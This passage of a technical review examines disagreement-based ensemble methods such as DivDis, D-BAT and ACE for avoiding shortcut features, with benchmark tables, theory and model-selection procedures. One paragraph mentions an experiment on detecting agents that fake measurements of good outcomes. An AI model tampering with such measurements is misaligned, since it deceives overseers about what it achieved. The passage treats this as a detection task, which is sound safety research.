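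The comparison is fairer when the other methods also get target labels. Lee and colleagues added labelled target examples to the source data for standard training, and separately used them to retrain the last layer of a standard network. DivDis did better with four labels than either of these methods did with 128, though only DivDis used the unlabelled photographs.

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on both constructed and natural data. For their main results, they trained two models and reported the one with the higher validation accuracy. When the shortcut is perfectly correlated with the label, choosing between the models this way requires labelled examples that break the correlation. Each cell below gives the accuracy of standard training, then that of D-BAT. These are ordinary test accuracies and cannot be compared with worst-group accuracies.

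| Dataset | Disagreement images from the test conditions | Disagreement images from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% → 90.2% | 27.1% → 90.1% |
| Digits with clothing | 52.9% → 94.8% | 52.9% → 89.0% |
| Digits with vehicles | 50.0% → 73.3% | 50.0% → 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% → 88.7% | Not tested |
| Office-Home | 50.4% → 51.1% | 51.7% → 51.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% → 93.1% | 80.3% → 88.8% |

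The researchers built a complete spurious correlation into the first three datasets. In the coloured digits, for example, every 1 is pink and every 5 is orange during training, but the test colours are random. The right-hand column uses five digits instead of ten, which makes guessing easier. D-BAT clearly learned something about shape.

D-BAT was only partly successful with vehicles. It scored 73.3 per cent, whereas a network given only the vehicle photographs reached 95.4 per cent in the original experiments on simplicity bias. DivDis scored just over 75 per cent on similar pairs. When the disagreement images showed frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks, D-BAT's score fell to 58.0 per cent, not far above guessing.

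The tests on collages of four small pictures have the same weakness. Lee and colleagues tested for each cue separately and reported the best member, chosen in hindsight.

| Cue | Upper bound | Gradient method, 16 models | DivDis, 4 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| House number | 89.7% | 72.1% | 75.1% |
| Clothing | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.1% |
| Small colour photograph | 68.7% | 58.4% | 53.4% |

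Guessing scores 50 per cent, so DivDis barely found the hardest cue even with an oracle choosing the head.

DiffDiv needs no target images, because a diffusion model generates the images on which the ensemble members disagree. Scimeca and colleagues counted how many models stopped relying on the easiest cue. Without a diversity term, ensembles relied only on that cue. With the term, the share of models that abandoned it was at most 14 per cent for colour in pictures of simple shapes, 38 per cent for ethnicity in the UTKFace face photographs, and 14 per cent for skin tone in CelebA. The models that abandoned the easiest cue had not necessarily found the intended one.

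Daniels and colleagues tested the effect of the mix rate directly. They ran ACE, DivDis and D-BAT at five mix rates from 10 to 100 per cent, on six image, text and toy datasets with complete correlation between the intended cue and the shortcut. They measured accuracy on both, and used test answers to match each head to a cue.

The results matched the theory. DivDis had its best results at a mix rate of 50 per cent and D-BAT at 100 per cent, and both did worse further from those rates. ACE with a lower bound of 10 per cent beat the others at a mix rate of 10 per cent. With a lower bound of 50 per cent, it beat them at mix rates of 50 per cent and above but did poorly below that. D-BAT had a low median accuracy throughout. Daniels and colleagues suggest that some datasets had two cues of similar difficulty, so D-BAT's first network did not clearly learn one or the other.

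### When the training data contain exceptions

The ordinary versions of Waterbirds and CelebA include some training examples that go against the shortcut, which other methods can use. Just Train Twice, for instance, trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. In CelebA, these might include blond men.

How well such methods do depends on how settings such as the size of that extra weight are tuned. Tuning for worst-group accuracy, unlike tuning for average accuracy, requires someone to have named the shortcut and labelled the groups. Lee and colleagues compare their worst-group accuracies for DivDis with published figures for Just Train Twice and a related method, Learning from Failure.

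| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

The columns tuned for average accuracy matter more when the shortcut is hidden, and DivDis leads in both. When the groups are known, it has no advantage on Waterbirds and trails Just Train Twice by 26 points on CelebA. The CelebA gap may arise because hair colour and gender are also correlated in the target photographs. DivDis pushes its heads towards independent answers, but correct classifiers for hair colour and gender would give correlated answers on those photographs.

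Daniels and colleagues also compared the disagreement methods on ordinary Waterbirds. They chose settings without target labels, but the reported scores use oracle test data. The figures after ± show the spread between runs.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, lower bound 50% | 92.8% | 70.9 ± 2.3% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 67.7 ± 8.1% |
| ACE, lower bound 10% | 88.9% | 53.9 ± 12.8% |
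| Standard training | 84.7% | 51.1 ± 10.2% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 33.1 ± 23.4% |

ACE's lead over DivDis is smaller than the spread across DivDis's runs, so it is safer to conclude only that both beat standard training. But both also had access to unlabelled target photographs, which standard training did not. The mix rate in Waterbirds is about 50 per cent, which suits DivDis and the first version of ACE but not D-BAT.

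D-BAT's result is hard to reconcile with its inventors' test, in which it averaged 88.7 per cent on Waterbirds. When Daniels and colleagues tested it, its runs varied enormously, and they had to choose its settings differently because the usual procedure gave extremely poor results. D-BAT's worst-group accuracy rose to 50.3 per cent when they trained the second model on labels for the background. This helps explain the failure, but labelling the background requires already knowing the shortcut.

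Lee and colleagues, who invented DivDis, reported worst-group accuracy of 81.0 or 85.6 per cent on the same benchmark, compared with 67.7 per cent here. They used target labels for tuning in their comparison. They also report that accuracy on held-out source data is good enough for choosing DivDis's settings, but the lower figure here casts some doubt on that.

### Diversity with labelled validation data

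A more recent method, described in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), gets higher scores but uses more information. The researchers take a network with standard training, freeze everything except its last layer, and replace that layer with 15 small classifiers. Each classifier has one "prototype" per class, a point in the network's feature space, and favours the class whose prototype is nearest. The researchers train the classifiers one after another on different random parts of the labelled validation data, and penalise prototypes of the same class for pointing in similar directions. The ensemble averages the classifiers' probabilities, so nobody has to select a single classifier.

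The validation labels help a lot. In Waterbirds, half of the validation photographs break the usual pairing of bird and background, so a model can learn directly from them that the background is unreliable. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains a single last layer on balanced validation data, is therefore a better comparison than standard training. The table gives worst-group accuracy for three methods that start from the same kind of network, without group labels in the training objective.

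| Dataset | Standard training | Deep feature reweighting | Prototype ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 73.7% | 81.9% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 63.2% | 64.4% | 69.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 63.8% | 69.3% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs in different settings) | 82.1% | 81.4% | 84.1% |
| ImageNetBG (objects on altered backgrounds) | 76.8% | 74.4% | 87.9% |
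| NICO++ (objects in different settings) | 35.0% | 38.0% | 50.0% |
| Living17 (unfamiliar kinds of animal) | 48.0% | Not reported | 54.0% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7% | 75.8% | Not reported |

On Waterbirds, the ensemble gains 22 points over standard training, but retraining one layer gains 20. The ensemble's advantage over retraining one layer is larger on several other datasets, including ones with natural photographs and text. Not all of this advantage comes from diversity, since the prototypes are a different kind of classifier. Across four datasets, going from one prototype per class to 15 raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 3.7 per cent of its starting value, which would raise an accuracy of 80 per cent to 83 per cent.

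The results "without group labels" still relied on some group labels, because To and colleagues tuned their settings and selected models by worst-group accuracy on part of the validation data. With group labels available throughout, the ensemble roughly matched the best earlier methods on Waterbirds and CelebA, but three earlier methods beat it on MultiNLI.

Scores from different papers can't be ranked together because their baselines differ too much. On Waterbirds, Daniels and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 51.1 per cent with standard training. To and colleagues list 69.1 per cent for the usual recipe, and got 77.9 per cent by training for longer and altering the images more. None of these results involved diversity, yet they span 27 points, which is more than most of the differences between methods.

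### New hospitals, new styles and ImageNet

The strongest result on a natural shift comes from Camelyon17. DivDis scored 90.4 per cent on images from an unfamiliar hospital, ahead of 86.7 per cent for Noisy Student, in which one model is trained on another's labels for unlabelled images. Every method in the comparison had about 600,000 unlabelled images, but DivDis also had 16 target labels for choosing its head.

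D-BAT scored 93.1 per cent when it trained on unlabelled images from the test hospital, and 88.8 per cent when those images came from a different hospital. The second score is the fairer comparison with DivDis, which used the official validation images, also from a different hospital. On this evidence the two methods are about equally good, and both improve on standard training. The result is stronger evidence that disagreement training helps models cope with new hospitals than that any member avoided a particular shortcut, because nobody has shown which cue the better models use.

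The drains in chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, described earlier, are a natural shortcut with a known cause. Lee and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. For sick patients without a drain, standard training had an AUC of 0.717, DivDis 0.737, and another method that used the same unlabelled images 0.721. For patients with a drain, all three methods had an AUC of about 0.90.

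DivDis therefore closed only a small part of the gap between the two kinds of patient. The researchers also helped it by choosing the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain. They could do this only because they knew about drains, so this help would not be available for a hidden shortcut.

D-BAT's gains on Office-Home were even smaller. It was trained on clip art and product pictures and tested on ordinary photographs. Its better model scored 51.1 per cent, against 50.4 per cent for standard training, a difference within the variation between runs. Averaging two D-BAT models gave 52.7 per cent, against 52.0 per cent for a plain ensemble. Perhaps no single shortcut explains the errors on 65 kinds of item, in which case learning a second cue would not help much.

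Rubinstein and colleagues applied disagreement training to ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images. Their method needs no target images because the members disagree on hard training examples. On ImageNet-R, a set of artworks and other renditions, a single standard model scored 44.7 per cent. Averaging the answers of five diversified members gave 48.7 per cent, and 50 members gave 53.8 per cent.

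When an oracle picked the best single member for each test set, however, a plain five-member ensemble whose members had different training settings did better than the methods designed for diversity. So the gain at this scale seems to come from averaging members that make different mistakes, as in the earlier example of a brown dog on grass, and is not evidence that one member found the intended solution.

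The same experiments produced an extreme case of diversity without accuracy. In one version, tuned to detect corrupted images, the five members gave five different answers to almost every image, including ordinary ones. This version classified only 1.0 per cent of ordinary images correctly.

### How much the benchmarks agree

A method that avoids one shortcut may not avoid another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared the worst-group accuracies of many methods across benchmarks. Waterbirds scores were only mildly correlated with CelebA scores and were negatively correlated with NICO++ scores. The methods' scores varied by similar amounts on Waterbirds and NICO++, so the negative correlation is not due to one benchmark having become too easy to distinguish the methods. DivDis fits this pattern, doing well on Waterbirds and poorly on CelebA. Much of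 the evidence for disagreement training comes from Waterbirds, so those results may not carry over to other shortcuts.

Benchmarks also tend to have more validation data than real projects. Delzer and Bender created harder conditions, with 800 training images, 200 validation images and a shortcut that was right 98 per cent of the time. Each of the two smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images. On their version of Camelyon17, a standard model scored 99.0 per cent on the validation data and 9.2 per cent on its worst test group.

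They tested five ways of correcting such a model, none of which was disagreement training. The table includes four of them. RR-ClArC uses labelled examples of the shortcut to penalise the model for responding to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters images until the model changes its answer, has a teacher judge whether the correct answer has also changed, and trains the model on the images where it has not. The teacher here was a model trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert.

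| Worst-group accuracy | Uncorrected | Deep feature reweighting | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of squares; shortcut: background | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Smiling; shortcut: watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair; shortcut: gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Camelyon17; shortcut: colour | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
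| Maturity of ovarian follicles; shortcut: size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Deep feature reweighting did best on the follicle images, a natural dataset with more exceptions. On the squares, it had only 32 images for retraining and hardly helped, whereas it scored 89.0 per cent on Waterbirds. Delzer and Bender note that reusing training images probably weakened the method, which works better with fresh ones.

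With two validation images in a group, accuracy on that group can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Some methods did better with error-prone automatic group labels than with the correct ones, which Delzer and Bender attribute mostly to unreliable model selection. Disagreement methods would have the same problem when someone uses only a few exceptions to the shortcut to tune the penalty or choose a model from the population.

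## Why disagreement alone does not guarantee the intended solution

Disagreement training helped a lot on some benchmarks and barely on others. This casts doubt on premise 3, that pressure towards diversity leads some member of the population to learn the intended solution. Benoit and colleagues tested this premise with DivDis and D-BAT. They mostly assumed an oracle that picks the best member, so a low score usually means that no member had learned the intended solution.

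### Two rules on a square

The simplest case uses points on a square. The intended rule separates left from right, and the shortcut separates top from bottom. All the labelled source points lie in the top-left and bottom-right quarters, where both rules give the same labels. The rules always conflict in the other two quarters, so the mix rate is the share of target points that lie there.

Every classifier is a straight line through the centre of the square, and one classifier has already learned the shortcut. Benoit and colleagues prove which line the next classifier learns under D-BAT and under a version of DivDis that trains its members one after another. For ordinary DivDis, which trains its heads together, they have experiments but no proof.

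| Mix rate | Method | What the new classifier learns | Target points it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | D-BAT | The intended rule | 100% |
| 100% | Sequential DivDis | A diagonal boundary | 50% |
| 50% | D-BAT | The opposite of the shortcut | 50% |
| 50% | Sequential DivDis | The intended rule | 100% |

At a mix rate of 75 per cent, the intended rule disagrees with the shortcut on 75 per cent of the target points. Sequential DivDis learns a tilted boundary that disagrees with the shortcut on only 50 per cent, where its penalty is lowest, and so gets 25 per cent of the points wrong.

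D-BAT has the opposite problem, because it penalises agreement even on target points where the shortcut is right. The proof assumes that classifiers are completely certain, so the penalty for any agreement is −ln 0, which is infinite. Even a thin strip of these target points then outweighs all the labelled examples, and the new classifier becomes the exact opposite of the shortcut, even though it then gets every source point wrong. In experiments with less certain classifiers, the boundary gradually turned towards the opposite of the shortcut as the mix rate fell from 100 to 50 per cent.

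The same pattern appeared in images that stack a handwritten digit with a vehicle or an item of clothing. Each method did best at the mix rate the theory predicts, and accuracy fell by up to 30 points at other rates. Neither choosing the best penalty weight for each mix rate nor adding members made up the loss.

The drop in accuracy was much smaller on CelebA, where hair colour was the intended cue and gender was the shortcut. When the mix rate fell from 100 to 50 per cent, D-BAT's average accuracy fell from 84.6 to 82.8 per cent, while sequential DivDis's rose from 84.8 to 86.1 per cent. The theory correctly predicts which mix rate suits each method, but not how much accuracy will fall when the rate and method are mismatched.

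Benoit and colleagues suggest collecting unlabelled data with a suitable mix rate, or estimating the mix rate and using that estimate to combine the two penalties. If the shortcut is hidden, someone would have to estimate how often it fails before knowing what it is.

### Seven ways to be different and wrong

A neural network can learn far more rules than the straight lines on the square. Suppose the target data consist of four photographs, all of cows, and write 1 for "cow" and 0 for "camel". The correct labelling is 1111. A sufficiently flexible network could fit every source photograph and still label these four in any of 16 ways. Seven of them are

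0000, 1010, 0101, 1100, 0011, 1001 and 0110.

Any two of these labellings agree on at most two photographs. For example, 1010 and 1100 agree on the first and last, while 1010 and 0101 agree on none. Seven classifiers with these labellings would be very diverse, but none would do better than guessing, because 0000 gets every photograph wrong and each of the others gets exactly two right.

The example extends to larger sets of photographs. A single photograph has two labellings, 0 and 1. Each time the number of photographs doubles, every labelling gives two longer ones, the labelling repeated and the labelling followed by its opposite. The labellings 0 and 1 become 00, 01, 11 and 10, which in turn become the seven above and 1111.

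No two of the longer labellings agree on more than half the photographs. Two that come from the same shorter labelling agree on the first half and nowhere else. When two come from different shorter labellings and both repeat their first half, or both reverse it, their second halves agree exactly as often as their first halves, so they agree at the same rate as the shorter ones. If one repeats and the other reverses, their second halves agree wherever their first halves disagree, so they agree on half the photographs overall.

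Each step doubles both the number of photographs and the number of labellings, so N photographs have 2N labellings. One is correct, and the other 2N − 1 (2,047 for 1,024 photographs) are at most 50 per cent accurate. If some photographs show camels, switching 0 and 1 for those photographs in every labelling makes the correct labelling match the photographs without changing how often any two labellings agree.

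Benoit and colleagues prove their version using Hadamard codes, a type of error-correcting code. They state it for any number of target examples, but the codes exist only for certain sizes, including every power of two. With three photographs, the proposition would require six labellings, counting the correct one, but no more than four can meet the condition. They also prove a version for some tasks with more than two classes. With five classes and 25 photographs, there are 124 labellings that are each at most 20 per cent accurate, and any two of them agree on at most 20 per cent of the photographs.

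These results show that useless diverse populations exist, but they do not show that training will produce one. That depends on the network's inductive bias, and sometimes a weak bias is enough to prevent it. Suppose the new classifier on the square can have a boundary of any shape, but gives target points in the top-left and bottom-right quarters the same labels as source points there. At a mix rate of 50 per cent, those quarters contain half of the target points, and the classifier agrees with the shortcut on all of them. To be independent of the shortcut, it must disagree on the other half, and only the intended rule does so. At 75 per cent, it must disagree on only two thirds of the points where the shortcut and the intended rule conflict. The penalty does not determine which two thirds, so the choice depends on the network's inductive bias.

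### Coherent solutions that are still wrong

In practice, DivDis and D-BAT do not produce members that label images arbitrarily. Benoit and colleagues tested this by training two new networks, with different starting weights, on a member's labels and measuring how often the two agreed on other images. Two such networks tend to agree more often when the labels follow a pattern both can learn than when the labels are random.

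On Waterbirds, this agreement was 0.84 for the correct labels and 0.55 for labels that were random outside the training set. For the labellings produced by members trained from scratch, it was 0.89 with D-BAT and 0.91 with DivDis, so new networks learned these labellings at least as consistently as the correct one. But the members' worst-group accuracy was only 25.3 per cent with D-BAT and 28.9 per cent with DivDis. When the members started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, the agreement was 0.86 for both methods, and worst-group accuracy rose to 59.1 and 81.3 per cent respectively. The members learned coherent patterns in both cases, but these were much closer to the intended pattern after pretraining.

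The kind of pretraining also matters. Benoit and colleagues compared ten starting points, eight of them pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows five, which use either ResNet-50 or a vision transformer (ViT), an architecture that processes an image as a sequence of patches. "Masked" pretraining trains the network to fill in hidden patches, and "contrastive" pretraining trains it to recognise altered copies of the same image. The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, on the version with complete correlation, and average accuracy for Office-Home.

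| Starting network | Waterbirds: standard training | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: standard training | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labelled images | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ViT, labelled images | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
| ViT, masked | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive (MoCo-v2) | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
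| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |

Using the second-best starting network instead of the best lowered scores by 10 to 21 points, depending on the method and dataset. The best network was ResNet-50 pretrained on labelled images for Waterbirds, and the ViT pretrained on labelled images for Office-Home. ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to this choice, since the masked ViT had the highest ImageNet accuracy but was not the best for either method on either dataset.

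On Waterbirds, the benefit of disagreement training depended on the network. It more than doubled the worst-group accuracy of the first ResNet-50 in the table, but with the ViT pretrained on labelled images, DivDis did worse than standard training. On Office-Home, the choice of network mattered far more than the method. D-BAT added at most about 6 points to any of the ten networks, whereas switching from ResNet-50 to the ViT, both pretrained on labelled images, improved standard training by almost 18 points.

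Adding more members did not make up for a worse network. On Waterbirds with the contrastive ResNet-50, the best of two DivDis heads scored 49.4 per cent and the best of five scored 48.4 per cent. D-BAT's second network, a ViT, scored 57.1 per cent, and the next three each scored about 45 per cent. DivDis did even worse as the number of heads rose towards 64, perhaps because the penalty is hard to minimise when averaged over so many pairs of heads.

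Waterbirds has one constructed shortcut, so two members can be enough to separate it from the intended cue. This weakens the evidence against large populations. On the collages with four cues, four heads worked better than two. Still, the experiments show that a larger population is no substitute for a suitable inductive bias.

Benoit and colleagues suggest giving each member a different architecture or pretraining, so that the population does not depend on a single bias. The ImageNet experiments by Rubinstein and colleagues offer some support for this, since the best member of a population with varied training settings outperformed the best member produced by the diversity methods.

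### The best network depends on the target data

A task may have no best network, even when the labelled data stay the same. Benoit and colleagues showed this for D-BAT with two architectures, a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a plain fully connected network) and the convolutional network ResNet-18. The task was to sort the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into two groups of five.

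Each architecture had its own shortcut, a labelling with no obvious human meaning that networks of that type learn more readily than the intended one. The researchers built a source set of about 12,000 images where both shortcuts match the intended labels. They also built two sets of about 24,000 unlabelled images each. In one set, the MLP's shortcut is always wrong and ResNet's is wrong half the time. In the other, this is reversed. They tested each network on held-out images of the same kind as its unlabelled set.

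| Unlabelled images | MLP accuracy | ResNet-18 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MLP's shortcut always wrong, ResNet's wrong half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet's shortcut always wrong, MLP's wrong half the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

As in the square example, D-BAT needs unlabelled data on which its first network's shortcut is always wrong. Each architecture therefore did well only with the unlabelled set on which its own shortcut was always wrong.

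The researchers compare this construction to an adversarial attack, so it shows what can happen rather than what is common. They did not test DivDis this way. The effect was also weaker when they compared ResNet-18 with a ViT, whose score fell from 76.4 per cent to 68.1 per cent on the images that suited it less. Still, the experiment shows why it can be hard to match a method to the mix rate. The networks learn different shortcuts, so the same target images can have a mix rate of 100 per cent for one network and 50 per cent for another.

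One response is to automate the choice of training method. In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney (2024) trained a selector on many datasets with different kinds of distribution shift. It ranks training algorithms by a dataset's characteristics, without running any of them first, and it identified good algorithms for unseen shifts in image, text and synthetic tasks. Such a selector can account for a hidden shortcut only if the characteristics it uses reflect that shortcut.

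### What a lower bound on the mix rate can guarantee

ACE addresses this more directly because it needs only a lower bound on the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues justify it using a proper scoring rule, which here means a loss that the correct solution minimizes. In the running example, the correct solution is a pair of heads, one using the animal and the other using the background.

With 100 target photographs and a lower bound of 20 per cent, ACE selects ten for each disagreement group. If at least ten show cows on sand and at least ten show camels on grass, a correct pair that is fully certain gives exactly the answers that ACE assigns, so its loss is zero, the minimum. If there are fewer than ten of either kind, ACE must also select other photographs, and the correct pair's loss is above zero.

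If the lower bound is 10 per cent and is split correctly between the groups, ACE's loss is therefore proper at every mix rate from 10 per cent up, whereas the losses of DivDis and D-BAT are each proper at only one mix rate. This bound can still be a poor choice, because ACE's accuracy with it fell as the mix rate rose.

Daniels and colleagues also tested their method for finding a better bound, which looks for a rise in loss on held-out source and target data. The signal was very strong on the two datasets with stacked images and moderately strong on Waterbirds and CelebA, but they used hindsight to choose the threshold for a rise.

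The held-out target photographs are essential to this method. Across the image and text datasets, ACE's combined loss on source and target data correlated almost perfectly with its test error, whereas lower loss on source data alone was associated with higher test error.

A proper loss does not guarantee the intended solution, because a wrong solution can reach the same minimum. Daniels and colleagues point out that standard training is also proper in this sense. But two copies of the background classifier fit the source data perfectly, just as the correct pair does.

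ACE rules out identical heads, but not every pair in which both heads are wrong. Suppose the 100 target photographs include ten cows on sand and ten camels on grass, all without fences. Another ten cows on grass and ten camels on sand are photographed with a fence, which never appears in the source data. One head classifies by background. The other also uses the background but reverses its answer when there is a fence. Both heads fit the source data, and they confidently disagree on the ten fenced cows and the ten fenced camels, so the loss is zero. The background head is wrong only about the cows on sand and the camels on grass, so it gets 80 photographs right. The other head is also wrong about the 20 fenced animals, so it gets 60 right.

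Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that members can disagree over unrelated features as long as the members fit the source data. They suggest penalising differences between the network's representations of source and target data, which could discourage it from using features like the fence. However, cows on sand are also missing from the source data, so the penalty would have to remove the fence without removing the combinations that separate the cues.

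The experiment on tampered measurements could have had this problem. The heads had to tell whether an agent had achieved a good outcome or had only faked the measurements of it. The target examples were also harder in general than the source examples, which gave the heads something else to disagree about. Still, ACE did better than DivDis on both datasets, and on one it came within a percentage point of the best existing method. The one-sided selection described earlier helped ACE. It suits this task because the agents tamper only when the real outcome is bad.

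### Shortcuts that nobody has thought of

ACE can estimate a mix rate without anyone naming the shortcut, which helps when the shortcut is hidden. But the estimate reflects how many examples the heads can confidently disagree on, whatever the disagreement is about. If 40 of the 100 photographs had fences, evenly divided between cows on grass and camels on sand, the loss could stay low for bounds up to 40 per cent, even though the background is misleading in only 20 photographs. A user with no idea what the shortcut might be could mistake the fence for the choice that the source data left open.

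The problem is worse if the shortcut never fails in the available data. If every target photograph also shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand, the animal classifier and the background classifier always give the same answer. Replacing one with the other therefore doesn't change any loss that depends only on those answers. In the CelebA experiment by Benoit and colleagues, accuracy at a mix rate of zero was 74.6 per cent for D-BAT, about 10 points below its best result, and 73.2 per cent for sequential DivDis, about 13 points below its best.

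Labels from several environments do not help either if the shortcut works equally well in all of them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove that for a linear model with normally distributed data, no amount of data is enough to identify the intended features if the misleading ones are related to the label in the same way in every environment. They conclude that a few very different environments can be more informative than many similar ones. In one of their synthetic tests, making the environments more different raised the share of intended features that their method found from 20 to 100 per cent. They did not study ensembles, but the limit comes from the data, so it would also apply to an ensemble trained on the same examples.

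Methods that compare more than the networks' answers can still find a second cue. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* describes a method that uses no target data. The method trains a network on the stacked digits and vehicles, finds the three strongest input directions in each of its weight matrices, and prevents the next network from using them. It then repeats the process, blocking more directions each time.

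The initial network relied entirely on the digits. Later networks detected finer curves in the digits while becoming more sensitive to the vehicles, so part of their diversity came from new ways of using the same shortcut. Eventually, swapping the vehicles caused errors on more than 60 per cent of images, which shows that the networks had come to rely on them. The digit and the vehicle always matched in training, so determining which of the two the labels were meant to describe required information from outside the training data.

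## Choosing among the models, or treating disagreement as a warning

Suppose disagreement training has worked, so that one member relies on the animal and another on the background. Both score perfectly on the source data, so developers need some other information to choose between them. If developers cannot choose, they can still treat each disagreement as a reason to be careful.

### Labelling the disputed examples

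A label helps to choose between two members only if they disagree about the example. In active querying for DivDis, Lee and colleagues rank the target examples by how much the heads' predictions differ, summed over all pairs of heads. A person labels the top-ranked examples, and the head that gets the most right is selected. In random querying, the person labels a random sample instead. The labeling can be done before training, but many of the labels are for photographs on which the heads agree, such as cows on grass.

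In the task that stacks digits with vehicles, active querying found the better head with one label, while random querying worked with 32. The researchers used 16 labels on most other tasks. Choosing between finished classifiers takes much less information than training a new one, which helps explain why DivDis with four target labels beat fine-tuning methods that had 128.

Lee and colleagues also prove how many randomly drawn labels are enough. Let N be the number of heads, Δ the difference in target error between the best head and the second best, and δ the acceptable chance of picking the wrong one. The number of labels is

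m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ².

The best head can fail to be selected only if some head's measured error is off by at least Δ/2. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, shows that the chance of this is at most 2e^(−mΔ²/2) for each head. Summing over N heads gives a bound of 2Ne^(−mΔ²/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

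The table shows the result for a 5 per cent chance of a wrong choice.

| Heads | Best two differ by 50 points | Best two differ by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 labels | 877 labels |
| 64 | 63 labels | 1,570 labels |

Each extra head adds another chance for a worse head to look good by luck, but the number of labels needed to identify the best head grows only with the logarithm of the number of heads, N. The gap in error between the best and second-best heads matters far more, because sampling noise can easily hide a small difference. Dividing the gap by five multiplies the number of labels needed by 25. But when the gap is small, choosing the second-best head does little harm.

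The bound is very conservative. At a mix rate of 10 per cent, the gap between a perfect animal classifier and a perfect background classifier is 10 points, so the formula requires 877 labels. But a single labelled photograph that breaks the usual pairing is enough to tell the two apart, and 29 random photographs have a 95 per cent chance of including one. Active querying would select such a photograph directly, but the bound does not cover it because the labels are no longer a random sample.

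Active querying can show which member is better without showing whether that member is good. In the earlier example, two heads relied on the background, and one of them reversed its answer whenever there was a fence. The head that ignored fences was right about every photograph on which the two disagreed, but wrong about every cow on sand. A fifth of the target photographs broke the usual pairing, so labelling 20 random target photographs would have about a 99 per cent chance of exposing the error. It therefore makes sense to label some random examples after choosing a member.

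### Choosing from a larger pool

With many members, it is harder to know which label would help most. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, present a method called CODA for choosing among ready-made classifiers:

1. Add up the models' probabilities for each example and take the class with the highest total as a provisional label.
2. Compare each model with the provisional labels to estimate how often it mistakes one class for another.
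3. Use these estimates to compute the probability that each model is the most accurate.
4. Ask a person to label the example that should most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best, update the estimates, and return to step 3.

CODA was tested on 26 tasks with images and text. In more than half, it needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one percentage point of the best, and in more than 80 per cent it needed fewer than 100.

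The provisional labels could be misleading when most of the pool shares a shortcut. If nine of ten models rely on the background, the provisional label for a cow in the desert is "camel", and the one model that relies on the animal starts with a poor rating. CODA gives the provisional labels little weight, so a person's labels can overturn them, but this may take more labels than usual.

### Inspecting what each member uses

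Lee and colleagues also show that a person can sometimes choose the right head without any target labels. They made Grad-CAM maps for two heads trained on the stacked digits and vehicles. On a random source image, both heads gave the same answer, but one map highlighted the digit and the other the vehicle. Someone who knows that the labels describe the vehicle can choose the right head from that one image. The maps for six more images were just as clear. The choice is easy here because the two cues occupy separate parts of the picture.

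Someone who labels an unusual example, such as a cow in the desert, must know the right answer but need not know what any model relies on. Inspecting the models instead requires knowing which cue the designers intended and recognising it on a map. Either method can require very little information from a person. In the game CoinRun, a person supplied one bit by choosing between two goals.

### Averaging, reweighting and deferring

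Averaging the members' predictions avoids having to choose one member. It helps when they make different mistakes, as with the brown dog on grass, but it can hide the right answer when each member follows a different interpretation of the training data. Lee, Williams and colleagues found in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) that an ensemble's average often did worse than one well-chosen member, especially on data very different from the training data.

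HyRe is a compromise between averaging the heads and choosing one. It gives each head a weight proportional to e^(−L), where L is the head's total loss on a few labelled target examples. For classification, L is the number of mistakes. If the animal classifier makes no mistakes and the background classifier makes one, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the background classifier makes four mistakes instead, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02.

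Counting mistakes also limits the damage from a wrong label. One wrong label can reduce a head's weight relative to the others by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. With cross-entropy, if a head gave the wrong label a probability of 0.001, that label would divide its weight by 1,000.

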